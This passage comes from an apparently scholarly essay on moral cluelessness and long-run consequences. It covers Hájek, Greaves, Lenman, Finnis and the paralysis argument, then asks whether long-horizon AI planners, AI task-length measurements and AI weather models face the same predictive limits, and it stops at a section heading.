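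Hájek thinks the comparison fails because most predictions can eventually be checked against what happens. People can watch a tossed coin land, but they have nothing to observe if the coin is never tossed. Defenders of plenitude therefore need a further basic fact for each of infinitely many unperformed acts, and he can't see what such a fact would consist in. This is a reason to doubt plenitude, though it doesn't show that it is false.

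Consequentialists can avoid the dispute by using chances. Even if the agent stays away from the pub, there is a chance of a half that the coin lands heads given that the agent goes. Hájek recommends judging acts by their expected value, calculated from such chances, and he thinks consequentialists need them anyway. Suppose a psychopath considers wiring a doomsday device to a fair coin. Billions of people might die if he did it, but it isn't true that they would, so a theory restricted to what would happen misses most of what is wrong with the act. *What Objective Consequentialism Must Be Like* defends a similar conclusion even for a deterministic world, for reasons unrelated to human ignorance.

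Perfect foresight would then mean knowing the chances of every outcome of every act, and the oracle could usually rank the acts again. Hájek thinks people can often rank acts without the oracle. He compares history to a Galton board, on which balls bounce down through rows of pegs. Nobody can predict where one ball will land, but moving the release point left moves the whole pile left. Similarly, he is almost certain that a killing spree makes the range of likely outcomes worse than a donation to Oxfam does.

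That seems right for killing sprees, but it helps less with bednets, where the donor doesn't know whether donating makes things better or worse overall. The repair also assumes that chances exist for everything that matters. If there is no fact about how likely a war in three centuries is given a donation today, not even a rough or comparative one, the oracle's calculation is incomplete.

### A future without an end

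Suppose there is a fact about what would follow from each act, the oracle knows it, and all goods share one scale. The oracle reports how much better or worse act A would be than act B in each future year, for ever:

+1, −2, +2, −2, +2, −2, …

The running total is +1 after one year, −1 after two, +1 after three, and so on. It never settles on a figure, so even for an agent with all the information, adding up the differences doesn't show whether A is better, B is better, or the two are equal.

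Adding up each future's value separately can fail to rank even well-behaved futures. A future worth 1 every year forever and a future worth 2 every year forever both have an infinite total, so the totals don't show that the second is better. Economists can compare such futures using the overtaking criterion, which Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi proposed in 1965, according to HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions*. Under this criterion, future A is better than future B if, after some year, A's running total is always higher than B's.

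| Yearly advantage of A | Running total | Overtaking verdict |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, +1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | A is better |
| +3, −2, +2, −2, … | 3, 1, 3, 1, … | A is better |
| +1, −2, +2, −2, … | 1, −1, 1, −1, … | No ranking |
| −2, +3, −2, +2, … | −2, 1, −1, 1, … | No ranking |

The last row contains the same yearly figures as the second row, with each pair of neighbouring years swapped. So the verdict can depend on the order of good and bad years, which is awkward for anyone who thinks all times matter equally.

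Other rules rank more pairs. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, apply a discount factor γ and examine what happens as γ approaches 1. For the differences in the third row, the discounted total is

1 − 2γ + 2γ² − 2γ³ + … = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ),

which shrinks to 0, so A and B come out equally good. But suppose A is better by 1 a year for 10 years, worse by 1 for the next 100, better for the next 1,000, and so on. The discounted total then swings between larger and larger gains and losses as γ approaches 1, and this rule doesn't rank the acts either. *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, an online post about the rule, accepts that it is incomplete but suggests that it may rank every pair an agent will meet in practice.

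Nobody is likely to find a rule that ranks every pair of futures. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) describes a result that several mathematical economists proved. If a ranking counts one future as better than another whenever it is better in some years and worse in none, and if reordering finitely many years makes no difference, then the ranking either leaves some pairs unranked or relies on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain mathematical objects exist without giving a way to construct them. So a complete ranking may exist that no agent could write down and use.

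Ord's method gives infinite sums values in a number system with many sizes of infinity. Whether the total in the third row is +1 or −1 then depends on an arbitrary choice in how the system is built, and Ord treats the answer as indeterminate. Some comparisons are the same whichever choice one makes. For example, adding 7 to one year's figure always raises the total by exactly 7.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues that ordinary acts raise the same problem as the example of alternating years if the future is infinite. The hidden effects of an act make the running difference between two acts a random walk, and over an endless future a symmetric random walk returns to zero infinitely often. Neither act stays ahead permanently, so the overtaking criterion doesn't rank any two acts, even saving five people and saving one. The effects would continue even if humanity died out. Wilkinson calculates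 that the gravitational effects of one extra person's bodily movements would typically shift the Earth's position by about a metre after 170 million years and by a billion kilometres after 300 million.

Ignoring the order of events doesn't help, because if all that matters is how many people live at each level of welfare, both acts lead to infinitely many people at every level and so are equally good. Wilkinson instead suggests graphing the running total and comparing the areas above and below zero, and says the balance is bound to go to infinity in one direction. That isn't true of the simplest random walk, with independent steps of +1 and −1, because its cumulative area also keeps changing sign. The method also makes the timing of good things matter, which Wilkinson admits is strange. *Chaos, add infinitum*, a paper on the same problem, likewise offers a solution with "peculiar implications"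 about adding up value.

Perhaps the future is finite. In a response to the talk, Michelle Hutchinson suggested that agents unsure about this might act as if it were, since only then can they compare their options. That is sensible practical advice, but Ord points out that infinities return unless the agent is certain that the future will end, and sometimes even then. Suppose the chance that humanity lasts beyond year n is 1/n. Humanity is certain to die out eventually, yet its expected duration in years is

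1 + 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …,

which is infinite. An oracle that knew the actual date of extinction could ignore this. In a world where there are only chances to know, it could not.

### When more information helps

Greaves's donor and the student choosing a career both lack a ranking of their options, and the two problems can look the same mathematically. The donor has a set of probability functions, while the student could have a set of evaluation functions that weigh lives against discoveries differently. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) use a set of evaluation functions for societies whose members disagree about how much inequality matters, for example in climate policy. For both the donor and the student, one option ranks above another only if it does so on every function. A small improvement, such as one more patient saved, may therefore not settle the student's choice, just as one more unit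 of near-term good didn't settle the donor's.

Learning more has different effects when the goods are hard to weigh against each other and when the evidence is imprecise. Suppose a town can build a clinic that adds 10 units of health or a library that adds 10 units of learning, and a unit of learning can acceptably be valued at anywhere from 0.5 to 2 units of health. If that value is w, the clinic's advantage is 10 − 10w, which ranges from −10 to +5. If a survey then shows that the clinic would add 12 units of health, the range shifts to −8 to +7 but is just as wide. If the survey shows 25 units, the range is +5 to +20, and the clinic wins on every acceptable weighting. Facts can therefore settle a lopsided choice between different goods, but they don't narrow the disagreement about weights. With imprecise evidence, the range comes from missing facts, so complete information reduces it to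 a single number.

Finnis would allow even less than this model does. If every positive weight is acceptable, then however much extra health the clinic provides, it is better only if it also provides at least as much learning as the library. Finnis accepts this kind of comparison in the case of the two remedies.

An agent with imprecise evidence has good reason to pay for research, run trials and put off decisions it can't reverse, because there is an answer to find. A single study may not help, and may even widen the range by raising a possibility nobody had considered. An agent choosing between incommensurable goods should find out what each option offers and then stop investigating. After that it needs a commitment, such as the student's decision to become a doctor, which gives her a basis for many later comparisons. A town that confuses the two problems could commission surveys for years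 over a disagreement about values, or treat a question as a matter of values when a cheap trial would have answered it.

Gathering information is also partly arbitrary. A donor who starts by studying birth rates may come to favour bednets, while one who starts with the effects on governments may turn against them. Christopher Jay has objected to one version of subjective consequentialism because it can make an act's permissibility depend on an arbitrary choice of which results to investigate. *Reply to Jay on Subjective Consequentialism and Deontic Variance* (2022) argues that this is harmless, because it may result from the best strategy for an agent with limited time and ability. The reply is more convincing for donors than for students, because two donors who share the same values would come to agree if they both learned everything. Two students who did so could still choose different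 careers, and Finnis would not think either had made a mistake.

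## Whether agents that do not maximize escape the problem

Objections from cluelessness count against maximizing in particular only if other ways of choosing avoid the problem. If everyone who cares about consequences is equally clueless, that is no reason to prefer one moral theory to another. Lenman and Finnis both think an agent can escape the problem by taking responsibility for less.

### Concern for what one can see

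On Lenman's view, an effect that even an ideally conscientious person could not have foreseen normally has no bearing on whether the act was permissible. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) quotes his advice about such effects, that agents "should ordinarily simply not regard them as of moral concern". He thinks people should attend to local projects and live with dignity and mutual respect, not try to promote good results over centuries. People can't escape responsibility by not looking, because the standard is what an ideally conscientious person could have foreseen. Bob, who didn't notice that the hamburger was rotten, would still be at fault.

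Lenman accepts that unseen effects matter, but in the way that earthquakes and meteor impacts do. Hitler's crimes were terrible, but we learn nothing from them about the character of someone who saved the life of one of Hitler's distant ancestors.

A post on the EA Forum with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, answers with a story about a magic box. The gods tell you that opening the box will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one. The post agrees that your ignorance leaves you no reason to open the box or to keep it shut, but argues that you should care enormously which it would do and badly want to find out.

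Now suppose a sealed note on the lid gives the answer. You should obviously read it, because of an effect you can't yet foresee. Lenman could agree, since an ideally conscientious person would read the note. But how hard such a person looks depends partly on how much the effects they can't yet foresee might matter, so unforeseen effects are a moral concern after all, at least when people can investigate them.

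It is also hard to say how likely an effect must be to count as foreseeable. Suppose people may ignore any risk below one in a thousand. They could then press a button that gives them a small benefit and has a 1 in 1,001 chance of killing someone. They could also press one with the same chance of killing a million people, which is about 999 expected deaths. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that the threshold has to fall as the possible harm grows. An agent who accepts this is weighing harms by their probability, and can't dismiss long-run effects merely because each one is unlikely.

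### Giving consequences some weight

Greaves argues that cluelessness is a worry for any plausible moral theory, because any such theory treats good consequences as at least one important consideration. She notes that J. J. C. Smart, Shelly Kagan and Elinor Mason say the same, whereas Lenman and several of his critics seem to treat the problem as specific to consequentialism.

How much cluelessness affects a theory depends on how the theory uses consequences. Suppose you have promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, but could raise money for bednets instead. One theory puts promises and consequences on the same scale. If keeping the promise is worth 100, and the fundraiser's knock-on effects could be worth anything from −1,000 to +1,000, then the advantage of keeping the promise is anywhere from −900 to +1,100. Someone who accepts this theory is as clueless as the maximizer, and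 can't tell whether to keep the promise.

On another theory, the promise settles the matter, and you should consider consequences only when choosing among options that break no rule. You then know what to do this Saturday, but next Saturday, when you have made no promises, you are as clueless as any other donor.

Samuel Scheffler's theory allows people to give their own concerns extra weight. Greaves points out that once someone has decided how much weight to add, they can try to maximize the expected total of the weighted values. If an evening of painting is worth 5 to you, you would have to multiply its value by more than 200 for it to outweigh a possible long-run loss of 1,000. So a modest preference for your own life doesn't remove the problem.

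### The argument for doing nothing

The abstract of *The Paralysis Argument*, as published in 2021, describes the problem for non-consequentialists as "greater still". The paper's target is the common view that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than both the reasons against allowing it and the reasons to help.

MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this view with a case from Philippa Foot. You are driving to rescue five people from the tide, but the only road is so narrow that you would have to run over someone walking on it. Most people think you must stop, even though the five will drown. This verdict requires more than killing being worse than letting die. The reason not to kill one person must outweigh the reason to save several.

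Their argument can be set out in eight steps:

1. Almost everything you do will eventually cause many deaths that nobody can foresee, and prevent many others.
2. You have no more reason to expect a particular unforeseeable death if you go out than if you stay at home, and the same is true of a particular unforeseeable rescue.
3. If you go out and the death follows, you have done harm. If you stay at home and it happens, you have only allowed harm.
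4. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing equal harm, and stronger than reasons to provide equal benefits.
5. Reasons to benefit people yourself are no stronger than reasons to let them benefit, or at least not by as much.
6. When you are uncertain, you should weigh possible outcomes by their probability.
7. So the unforeseeable effects favour staying at home, and they are large enough to outweigh whatever good you could foreseeably do by going out.
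8. So you should do as little as possible.

Accident statistics support the first step. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every thousand accidents are fatal. So if your trip to the supermarket leads to the birth of a hundred future motorists, they will be involved in about one fatal accident in total. But the trip also prevents the births of other people, some of whom would have caused accidents.

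The fifth step uses an example in which you have the only vial of a drug. You can save one person with it, or let someone else use it to save five people you can't reach. If benefits you provide yourself got as much extra weight as harms you cause yourself, you should save the one. MacAskill and Mogensen think it's clear that you should let the other person save the five.

Some arithmetic shows how the argument works. Suppose that N unforeseen deaths and N unforeseen rescues will follow whether you go out or stay at home. Each counts as 1, except that a death you cause counts as h. The unforeseen effects of staying at home add up to N − N = 0, and those of going out to

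N − hN = −(h − 1)N.

A consequentialist gives harms and benefits equal weight, so h is 1 and the result is also 0, as in the expected-value reply to Lenman. The mirror-image stories do not cancel out for an agent who gives harms and benefits unequal weight. If h is 1.01 and N is 1,000, the result is −10, and a doctor who could save nine patients by going to work should stay at home.

MacAskill and Mogensen don't think anyone should live like this. They take the conclusion to show that the fourth step is flawed, unless non-consequentialists can find a fault elsewhere in the argument.

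### Ways out of paralysis

Step 3 might be wrong, since staying at home also changes who is born. On Jonathan Bennett's account, you make something happen if only a small share of the ways you could have behaved would have led to it, and keeping still can be one of those ways. For example, if an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until they suffocate, you have done more than let them die. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that such cases are unusual. They add that a whole future could depend on your keeping still even if no single death in it did. They also expect that if keeping still isn't the way to do least harm, something almost as bad will be, such as never making plans.

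Another response to step 3 is that you don't do harm if the harm comes about through other people's voluntary acts. But an arms dealer who sells weapons to a murderous dictator does harm in the sense that matters, even though other people fire them. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* looks for a narrower notion of cause that would still cover the arms dealer. On this notion, your parents' marriage caused your birth but your mother's schoolteacher did not, even though you might never have existed without that teacher.

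*Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich 2025) offers one way to draw this line. A causal link is sensitive if small changes in the circumstances would break it. Smoking causes cancer in people with very different lives, so that link is fairly insensitive. But helping an old lady across the road leads to the birth of a particular child only because countless other things happen just as they do. Friederich thinks it arbitrary to call the help "the" cause, and uses this to explain why such effects have little ethical significance. By the same reasoning, someone who drives to the supermarket doesn't do the harm that follows centuries later.

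This can't be the whole answer. If someone spins the cylinder of a revolver, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger, the result depends on tiny details of the spin, but if the gun fires, the shooter has certainly killed the stranger. Pulling the trigger made the stranger more likely to die, while the trip to the supermarket doesn't seem to make anyone more likely to die. The trip is as likely to save any given person as to kill them, and the driver gets some groceries, so nobody would have grounds to object to it beforehand.

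MacAskill and Mogensen test this reply by imagining an ambulance whose software disables the brakes whenever running over a pedestrian would save more patients on board. The ambulance might improve everyone's chances of survival, but they think it would be wrong to use it. Ordinary ambulances also occasionally kill pedestrians, and towns run them because everyone is safer with them. Using the special ambulance seems wrong because its makers plan for it to run over people it could have stopped for. People driving to the supermarket have no such plan, so the example probably doesn't refute the reply.

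The reply that no one has grounds to object works only if the risks are balanced. In Greaves's bednet case, nobody knows whether the donation makes a given person in the next century more or less likely to die young, so the donor can't claim that no one has grounds to object. The reply therefore fails in the cases that Greaves finds most troubling.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different response, which is to aim at improving the long run. If you work to prevent human extinction, you are weighing a vast intended benefit, rather than a small one, against vast unforeseeable harms. But then almost everything you do must serve future generations. Non-consequentialists often complain that consequentialism demands too much, and anyone who adopts this response has to give up that complaint.

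The agent also has to know which projects improve the long run. Friederich argues that serious attempts to shape the distant future tend to be unpredictable and can easily backfire. This risk is especially bad for an agent who gives extra weight to the harms it causes. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 40% chance of causing 1,000 deaths. A consequentialist expects a gain of 600 − 400 = 200 lives. An agent who counts the harms it causes double gets 600 − 800 = −200, and should not take on the project.

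The remaining option is to stop giving extra weight to doing harm. This avoids paralysis, but it also removes the usual explanation of why you must not run over the person on the road to the beach.

### Intended harm and side effects

Finnis can reject step 4 without treating all harms alike, because what matters most on his view is what a person intends. His ban on acts that only damage a basic good (section V.7 of *Natural Law and Natural Rights*) covers damage that is one's end or means, as he explains in his 1990 article. It doesn't cover harm that someone foresees and accepts as a side effect. A driver who goes to buy milk doesn't intend anyone's death, so the ban doesn't apply, however many people die as a result.

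Every choice has side effects, if only because it leaves other things undone, as when a scholar who investigates one question leaves others unanswered. The consequences of these side effects are incalculable, but Finnis holds that it is always reasonable to disregard some of them and often reasonable to disregard them all.

He doesn't think every unintended harm is permissible. People should try to minimize the damage their projects do, and they must be fair. His test is whether you would have thought the act reasonable if you had been the person harmed. He still has to explain which side effects people may ignore.

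Suppose a town must bury toxic waste. A shallow pit is cheap, but in about 300 years it will leak into the drinking water and kill people. A deep pit will never leak, but it will raise taxes. Nobody on the council wants to poison anyone, so the choice depends entirely on side effects.

The council can ignore how the digging will change who is born. It has no reason to think one pit will lead to better people than the other, and no one could fairly complain.

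It can't ignore the leak. The councillors wouldn't accept a leak of this kind into their own water. Finnis (1990) says that fairness allows people to be treated differently only because of unavoidable limits on what one can do, or because the basic goods themselves require it. A birth date three centuries away doesn't look like a reason of either sort. (The victims might admit that they would never have been born if the council had dug the deep pit. But Finnis can reply that the poison damages their health all the same.)

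The higher taxes are harder to assess. They might slow the growth of the local economy, which could leave later generations with worse hospitals, or with cleaner air. Under Finnis's test, the council has to imagine being the person harmed, but it doesn't know who that would be, or whether slower growth would do harm overall.

Finnis says that legal standards of reasonable foresight rest almost entirely on a society's commitments and moral judgments, not on calculation. So a town committed to clean water might consider the leak and ignore the growth, while a town committed to prosperity might do the opposite. This is uncomfortably close to what he criticizes in the officials who collectivized the farms, who also focused on the consequences that suited a goal they already had. Finnis can reply that fairness limits which commitments are acceptable, so the council may not ignore the leak just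 because the victims are strangers. But fairness doesn't determine what the council should do about an effect that might be good or bad.

The council could adopt Greaves's definition and ignore any effect that it has no overall reason to think more likely with one pit than the other. It could do this without adding up goods of different kinds. But when there are serious reasons on both sides, as with economic growth, the definition gives the council no guidance except to keep weighing them.

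Finnis has one advantage over the maximizer. He holds that most situations have several incompatible but acceptable options, and that people "should not dream of finding a best answer". If the deep pit is fair to the people who will drink the water and to those who will pay for it, the town may dig it without knowing whether it is the best option for the next thousand years. A maximizer has to know which pit is better, or at least which has the higher expected value.

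This advantage shrinks as the possible side effects get worse. If some geologists feared that digging the deep pit would set off an earthquake and others thought it would prevent one, the council couldn't ignore the question just because experts disagreed. Human extinction is the extreme case. In a footnote, Finnis quotes with apparent approval the philosopher Brian Barry's conviction that it would be wrong to take risks with the continuation of human life, even if its survival didn't maximize happiness. But Mogensen's case for cluelessness depends largely on the possibility that ordinary donations slightly raise or lower the risk of extinction. Someone who shares Barry's conviction needs a better reason to ignore such tiny changes than that they are side effects.

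### One's own life

A person who cares only about their own life also has to choose without knowing what will follow from their choices. Greaves says cluelessness has the same structure in private decisions, including those of someone who cares only about their family. People making selfish choices also need the principle of indifference, as Mason argued in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*.

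There are often serious reasons on both sides as well. In one of Friederich's examples, a couple deciding whether to have children have good reasons to expect the unforeseeable consequences to be mostly good and good reasons to expect them to be mostly bad. Putting their own happiness first wouldn't tell them how to weigh these reasons.

But prudence is easier because a human life is short. Suppose one job is visibly better for you than another by 50 units, and the choice also has 10,000 independent hidden effects on your life, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The visibly better job then has about a 69% chance of turning out better. With a million hidden effects, as there might be if you cared about all your descendants, the chance falls to about 52%. DiGiovanni pointed out that people can also learn from how similar choices turned out for others.

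If someone takes a sensible job and dies in a crash on the way to work, their friends will call them unlucky, not imprudent. Nobody concludes that prudence has nothing to do with how well a life goes. This is awkward for Lenman, because his argument from ignorance seems to refute maximizing one's own good too. He could accept this and say that prudent people don't maximize either.

Finnis thinks that instead of maximizing, people should make commitments and not abandon them lightly, while looking for better ways to carry them out. They should also stay detached enough from any particular project that its failure wouldn't leave their lives without meaning. A doctor can follow this advice without predicting how her career will go, but it is less helpful to a student who is still deciding between medicine and law.

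## Whether long-horizon AI planners face the same indeterminacy

Finnis advises people to make commitments instead of maximizing, but engineers have built some AI systems to maximize explicitly. Such a system, called a planner, predicts the results of each available action, adds up the value of those results and takes the action with the highest total.

Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write consequentialism as a discounted sum like the one in reinforcement learning, with the goodness of each future state of the universe in place of the reward. They note that reasonable people can disagree about how good each outcome is, how likely an action is to bring it about, and how much the distant future counts. Finnis's main objection is to judging how good outcomes are, and Lenman and Greaves find difficulties in judging how likely they are.

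### How a planner scores an action

Suppose a bank uses a planner to decide whether to lend to an applicant. The planner needs a model of the world, which predicts how a borrower's finances change from one year to the next, and a reward, which is the bank's profit each year. If it simulates only three years ahead, it also needs an estimate of all later profit, which it has learned from earlier customers.

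Say the model predicts a profit of 2 a year, the estimate at the end of the third year is 20, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Lending then scores

2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 20 = 20.

Lending scores 20 and refusing scores 0, so the planner lends. Only 5.42 of the 20 comes from the three simulated years, and the rest comes from the learned estimate. With γ = 0.99, lending to the same customer would score 200, and 97% of that would come from years the planner didn't simulate.

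The bank can train the estimate without observing the whole future. After each year, a learning rule adds that year's profit to γ times the customer's new estimate, and moves the old estimate towards the sum. If the old estimate was 15, the profit was 2 and the new estimate is 20, the sum is 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, so the old estimate rises. Over many customers, these updates carry information about late defaults back to the estimates for the early years. But if the bank is only ten years old, it has never seen a loan reach its thirtieth year. Its estimate for that year is an extrapolation, and the rule passes any error in it back to all the earlier estimates.

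The learned estimate saves a lot of searching. A planner with ten possible actions a day has 10²⁰ possible plans for the next twenty days, far too many to simulate one by one. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, explains this kind of difficulty with a salad bar, where two delicious ingredients can taste awful together, so you have to judge each combination separately. Thirty ingredients make more than a billion possible salads, and at one a second you would need about 34 years to imagine them all. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more ingredients in the same time.

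Stenseke finds similar combinatorial explosions in most of the moral problems he analyses and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. His argument resembles Finnis's about innumerable alternatives and has the same weakness, because one plan may be best even if no machine can find it. Cluelessness is also a different problem, since Stenseke's diner can tell at once how good any given salad would be, while even the fastest planner may be unable to compare even two plans by their effects over the next thousand years.

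### The length of a task

In current discussions of AI, "horizon" often refers instead to how long a task an agent can manage, as in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

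METR published its latest measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's summary, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

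The trend is more certain than the individual figures. In the new set of tasks, METR mostly estimated the human times instead of measuring them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR's analysis treats human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour week could become anything from 17 to 92 hours. Equal multiples of task length also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates from results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

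Everyday work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. According to Faisal's account of this analysis, the agents completed real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% reliability. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

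None of these figures measures how far ahead an agent values outcomes. METR warns that its measure reflects the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent acts, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. An agent might do a week's worth of programming for a reward that depends only on whether the program passes its tests that evening. If the length of the tasks agents can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a thousand years of human work in a little under five years. Being able to do such a task wouldn't by itself tell an agent what a donation made today will have caused by the year 3000.

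(The agents in METR's tests are language models with tools, and their success doesn't show that they score actions as the loan planner does.)

Some of METR's newer tasks come closer to the problem of cluelessness, because nobody can check the answers automatically. In one, METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff graded the results. Faisal reports that none of the designs was good enough to use, though Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. So models are getting better at this kind of judgment too. But METR's staff could judge the designs by reading them, which nobody can do for a plan covering the next thousand years.

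### How small errors add up

A model can be nearly perfect for one step and badly wrong about the total. Suppose a factory has a machine that earns 1 an hour. The factory's planner has a model on which the machine never breaks down. In fact there is one chance in a thousand each hour that it breaks for good. With γ = 0.999, the planner values the machine at

1 / (1 − 0.999) = 1,000,

but its true value is about 500. If a dealer offers to swap it for a slower machine that earns 0.6 an hour and really never breaks, which is worth 600, the planner turns the offer down.

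A standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, sets a limit to such mistakes. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and R, and that the model gets them right. Suppose also that for every state and action, the probability it gives to any event at the next step is off by at most ε. Then for any policy, the value calculated from the model is off by at most

γεR / (1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is there because a single wrong step can lead to a future worth up to R/(1 − γ) more or less than the real one. The other is there because the model can go wrong at every step, and 1/(1 − γ) is the total weight of all the steps. (Some textbooks measure ε by adding up the differences in probability over all outcomes. That counts each error twice, so their formula has an extra ½.)

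For the factory, R is 1 and the lemma gives 999. Since no policy can be worth less than 0 or more than 1,000, this limit is almost useless. The lemma is also somewhat too pessimistic, because it lets a prediction that has already gone off course go off course again at full cost. If we count only the first departure, the limit becomes

γεR / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)],

which is about 500 in this case. The factory's planner makes an error of exactly that size, so no general formula can promise anything better. The table shows how the limits grow when ε is 0.001 and R is 1.

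| γ | Largest possible total | Limit from the lemma | Tighter limit | Tighter limit as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99,990 | 9,091 | 91% |

Reducing the last figure to 1% would require cutting the model's error per step from one in a thousand to about one in a million. Planning with a lower γ than one believes in also shrinks the error, but it gives later results less weight.

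These are worst cases, and many real cases are milder. If mechanics can repair the machine in ten hours on average, it stands idle only about 1% of the time, and the planner overvalues it by about 10 instead of 500. An error does the most damage when the model is wrong about something permanent. This matters for a planner concerned with the whole future, because extinction and changes in who is born are permanent.

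A planner may also rank its options correctly while getting all their values wrong. If every machine on the market breaks down at the same rate, a planner that fails to account for breakdowns overvalues each machine in the same proportion and still buys the best. The bednet case is different because giving bednets and granting wishes to sick children probably differ in their effects on population and government, and the donor's picture of the world is least accurate about those effects.

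### What weather models show

AI weather models are useful for studying how errors grow, because they are learned models of the world and people can check their predictions every day. GraphCast, made by Google DeepMind, uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours from now. Each prediction then becomes the current state for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

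Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that a weather model forecast worse when it used shorter time steps, even though shorter steps represent the atmosphere in more detail. They tested four versions of the model, Pangu-Weather, which move forward in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0.

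The 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, so it has more chances to go wrong, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the main cause is the training data. They trained 12 networks of the same design on a toy atmosphere in which 8 large, slow quantities interact with 256 small, fast ones. Some networks were trained on all the quantities at short intervals, and others on only the large quantities or only occasional snapshots. The network with the fullest data reproduced the toy atmosphere most accurately, including the "butterfly effect", in which tiny disturbances grow very fast and spread to larger scales. But its forecasts of the large quantities were about seven times worse than those of the network with the coarsest data. The coarse network had learned how the small quantities affect the large ones on average, but not their rapid growth of errors.

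This gives some support to Hájek's comparison of history with a Galton board. A planner may not need to follow every collision to predict where most of the balls will land. But the coarse weather models learned their averages from about forty years of records, in which similar situations came up many times, and nobody has comparable records of many histories in which donors did and did not buy bednets.

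### Whether better prediction would help

Since the 1960s, meteorologists have mostly believed that nobody can usefully forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested this limit with GraphCast. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly made small changes to the model's estimate of the starting weather to bring its forecast closer to what actually happened over the following days. The final changes were about as large as the usual errors in such estimates.

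At ten days, the average squared error of the forecasts fell by 86%, and even in the least successful case it fell by 77%. In a subset of 61 forecasts tuned using 32 days of later weather, forecasts of pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33.

However, Vonich and Hakim found the right starting states by using the weather they were trying to predict, and they say they have no way of finding them in real time. Applying their average change to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all of the gain came from changes specific to each date. Some of the changes also seem to compensate for faults in GraphCast, since the new starting states cut the four-day forecast error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather.

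Hassanzadeh and colleagues give another reason for caution. GraphCast lacks the rapid growth of tiny errors that physics-based models show, and a model whose errors grow slowly may be easier to steer towards a known outcome. But Vonich and Hakim compared their forecasts with the actual weather, and they suggest that small-scale errors may matter less to large-scale weather than meteorologists thought. The two results are compatible, and it is still unclear which feature of the real atmosphere sets the limit.

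Better measurement extends forecasts slowly. In the improved forecasts, the squared error doubled about every 5.8 days during most of the first two weeks. If it went on growing at that rate, making the starting squared error a thousand times smaller would add about ten doublings, or 58 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add another 58. Card and Smith point out that even complete knowledge of causes would not let us predict a chaotic system far ahead, because we never know the present exactly. So no planner is likely to foresee which particular children will be born in the 23rd century because someone crossed a road today. That matters little if Greaves is right that such effects cancel out in expectation. For her harder cases, the planner needs to predict broad trends, such as whether saving children's lives makes populations larger.

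Some evidence suggests that people can predict broad trends over decades. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about nuclear proliferation and changes to national borders over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. Both topics change slowly, which gives long-range forecasters their best chance of being right.

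AI systems may well turn out to be better forecasters than these experts, but finding out how far ahead their advantage lasts will take a long time. A system released in 2026 can have a record of at most a few months on questions whose answers nobody knew when it was trained, and no one can score its 25-year forecasts until 2051. Asking it to predict 2015 from the facts of 1990 is a poor substitute, because its training data probably includes what happened.

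Even a perfect score on such questions would not show that a planner can predict the effects of its actions. Tetlock's experts forecast what would happen, while a planner needs to know what difference an action would make. There is nothing to observe for the option not taken, as with Hájek's coin that nobody tossed. Researchers can still estimate short-run effects by giving bednets to some villages, chosen at random, and comparing them with villages that received none. They cannot do the same for the effects of bednets on the whole world over three centuries, because they have no second world to use as a comparison.

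### Definite tasks and open-ended ones

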